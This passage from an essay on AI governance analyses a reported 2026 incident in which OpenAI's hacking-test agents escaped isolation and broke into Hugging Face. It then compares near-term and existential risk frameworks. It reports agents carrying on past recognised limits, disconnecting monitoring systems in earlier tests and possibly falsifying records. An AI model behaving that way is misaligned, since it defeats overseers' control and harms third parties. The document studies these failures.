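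They are right about responsibility. OpenAI chose the exercises, the number of agents and the software meant to separate them. METR understands that this software was never designed to stop different users from communicating. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* adds that about 95% of the agents involved came from one unreleased model. OpenAI called this model "highly-persistent", so its staff knew something about how it behaved.

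A company can be responsible for a system it doesn't fully control, just as a dog's owner can be responsible when the dog bites. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes this point against people who responded to the news by saying that software has no intentions. Hugging Face would have had the same intruders in its systems whether or not software can have intentions.

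The incident also weakens an argument by Loi and colleagues. They write that worrying about superintelligence costs companies nothing, because either the AI stays under control or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. In July, OpenAI lost control of some agents, everyone survived, and the company had to answer to its victim and the public.

### What the critics' demands would have changed

Gebru and her co-authors asked companies to publish their training data and model designs. That would not have warned Hugging Face about the break-in, but reports of earlier incidents might have. Platformer quotes Reuters on earlier tests in which agents had disconnected monitoring systems, though Reuters couldn't establish whether those events were linked to the break-in. If OpenAI had been required to report those events to a regulator, someone outside the company could have asked about isolation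 before July.

Platformer notes that no American rule required OpenAI to publish as much as it did afterwards. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had to ask for the agents' records on social media. Among the nine cases, the EU's duty to report serious incidents comes closest to a remedy. Disclosure also depends on technical work, because records falsified by an agent will mislead readers.

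**Liability.** Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers rather than his marketing team would have written his press release. Under strict liability, Hugging Face could claim damages without proving that OpenAI had been careless. The prospect of paying would give a company a strong reason to isolate its agents properly, though it would still have to work out how. Liability is least useful against the worst accidents, which could leave nobody to sue or cause more damage than any company could pay for.

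**Worker protection.** Better pay and mental-health care for data workers would have made no difference here, since nothing in METR's account suggests their conditions contributed. Protection for OpenAI's own engineers might have helped if any of them had doubts about the exercise and feared for their jobs. According to Platformer, OpenAI in effect left the agents unattended for days. A labour inspector could require enough staff to watch a dangerous test around the clock, as in a chemical plant.

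**Community consent.** Nobody asked Hugging Face whether it wanted to take part in a hacking test, and OpenAI couldn't have asked because it didn't know Hugging Face would be involved. A dataset's licence wouldn't have stopped the agents either. Consent could have mattered earlier, if OpenAI had needed a permit to run tens of thousands of hacking agents. Roxbury residents obtained years of extra safety reviews for a microbiology laboratory this way. A permit hearing would still need experts who could judge whether the agents' isolation would hold.

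This break-in would not have happened if OpenAI's staff had refused to build the persistent model or to run the exercises, or if OpenAI had followed Gebru's preference for small systems with a defined task. But if OpenAI had built the model and skipped only the exercises, it might have released the model without learning its capabilities.

This accident is a problem for several of the critics' proposals because it happened during a test. Klein and D'Ignazio, the Blueprint and the Zero Trust framework all call for companies to test systems before release. Rules that begin when a product goes on sale would not have covered it. AI Now and DAIR's 2023 demand that Europe regulate a model's original development as well as its applications was better suited to the problem. So was the pause letter's call for shared safety protocols that outside experts would help to write and audit.

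None of these measures would have shown OpenAI how to keep the agents isolated or detect their messages. Khlaaf could reply that engineers already know how to do this, and she may be right about tests. But companies sell agents to work on customers' computers, where they need access to email, files and the internet to be useful. Such an agent has to stay within its task even when it finds a way around its limits, and the agents in July recognised their limits and carried on. Finding out why is a problem for alignment research. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour. None of the feminist or Indigenous programmes discussed here trains people to answer that question.

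### Attempts to join the two sets of concerns

Several researchers have argued that near-term and long-term concerns about AI should not be treated separately. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect between them a mistake. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that AI already in use could worsen other existential risks through its effects on politics and society.

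Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, developed this idea furthest. In the usual picture, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival and overwhelms everyone in a short time. In her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

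She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe any official source, and governments busy with their own crises can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each problem makes the next one harder to contain, though none would have ended civilisation by itself.

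For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development, modelled on the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She also wants researchers to give the decisive and accumulative hypotheses equal attention.

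Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The example supports only half of her claim, because most countries recovered from the pandemic. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the real world is complex and that monitoring and simulations would help. This is a reasonable research plan, but until someone builds such a simulation, the accumulative hypothesis has no better evidence than the decisive one. Her story also relies on some very large shocks, including the attack on the power grids, so it shows less about the effect of small harms than it seems to.

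Harm-centred critics have a different reason to be wary. If discrimination matters because it might contribute to a collapse, then discrimination that leads to no collapse appears to matter less. Kasirzadeh doesn't say this, but she accepts that not all social risks could become existential. A program that turns away Black tenants in one city probably never will become an existential risk, but the tenants still have a claim against its owner. Whyte could add that Kasirzadeh's account, too, places the collapse in the future, although some peoples have already been through one.

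Someone who fears a decisive catastrophe could object that strong democratic institutions might not help against a superintelligent system, and that giving every social risk equal attention would take researchers away from a technical problem that few people can work on. This objection is stronger if such a system might arrive soon than if it is decades away, which would leave time to work on both the social risks and the technical problem.

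In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) offer a method that large companies already use to deal with likely small losses and unlikely disasters at the same time. These companies place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put human extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it on to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The 2023 pause letter asked for the last of these, at least temporarily.

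The grid would at least make people state their assumptions. Someone who thinks extinction gets too much attention could say whether she disputes its likelihood or thinks society has enough resources to deal with both extinction risk and discrimination. But the ratings would depend on who fills in the grid. Tenants and content moderators, whom governments rarely consult, would probably rate the impact of discrimination higher than an executive would. Longtermists would object that no scale with a maximum score can represent the loss of every future generation. The option to tolerate the risk of extinction would also alarm them, since nobody could correct that decision afterwards.

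Sætra and Danaher doubt that Bender, Gebru or Torres would take part, and quote Bender's view that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies". Loi and colleagues go further, arguing that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermists assign overwhelming value to preventing extinction, because that valuation will always override concern for present harm. This is true of a strict expected-value calculation, but many people who fear an AI catastrophe don't use one. They fear for people alive today, and the disagreement with them is mostly about evidence.

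The two sides need much less agreement to cooperate on particular rules. Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI as possible areas. Since July 2026, independent investigation of serious accidents has been an even better candidate. Khlaaf wants to know which basic precautions OpenAI neglected, and METR wants to know which training runs produced the agents' behavior. The same investigators could answer both questions if they had access to the company's records and staff. Lawmakers could grant that access without settling whether AI could one day cause human extinction.
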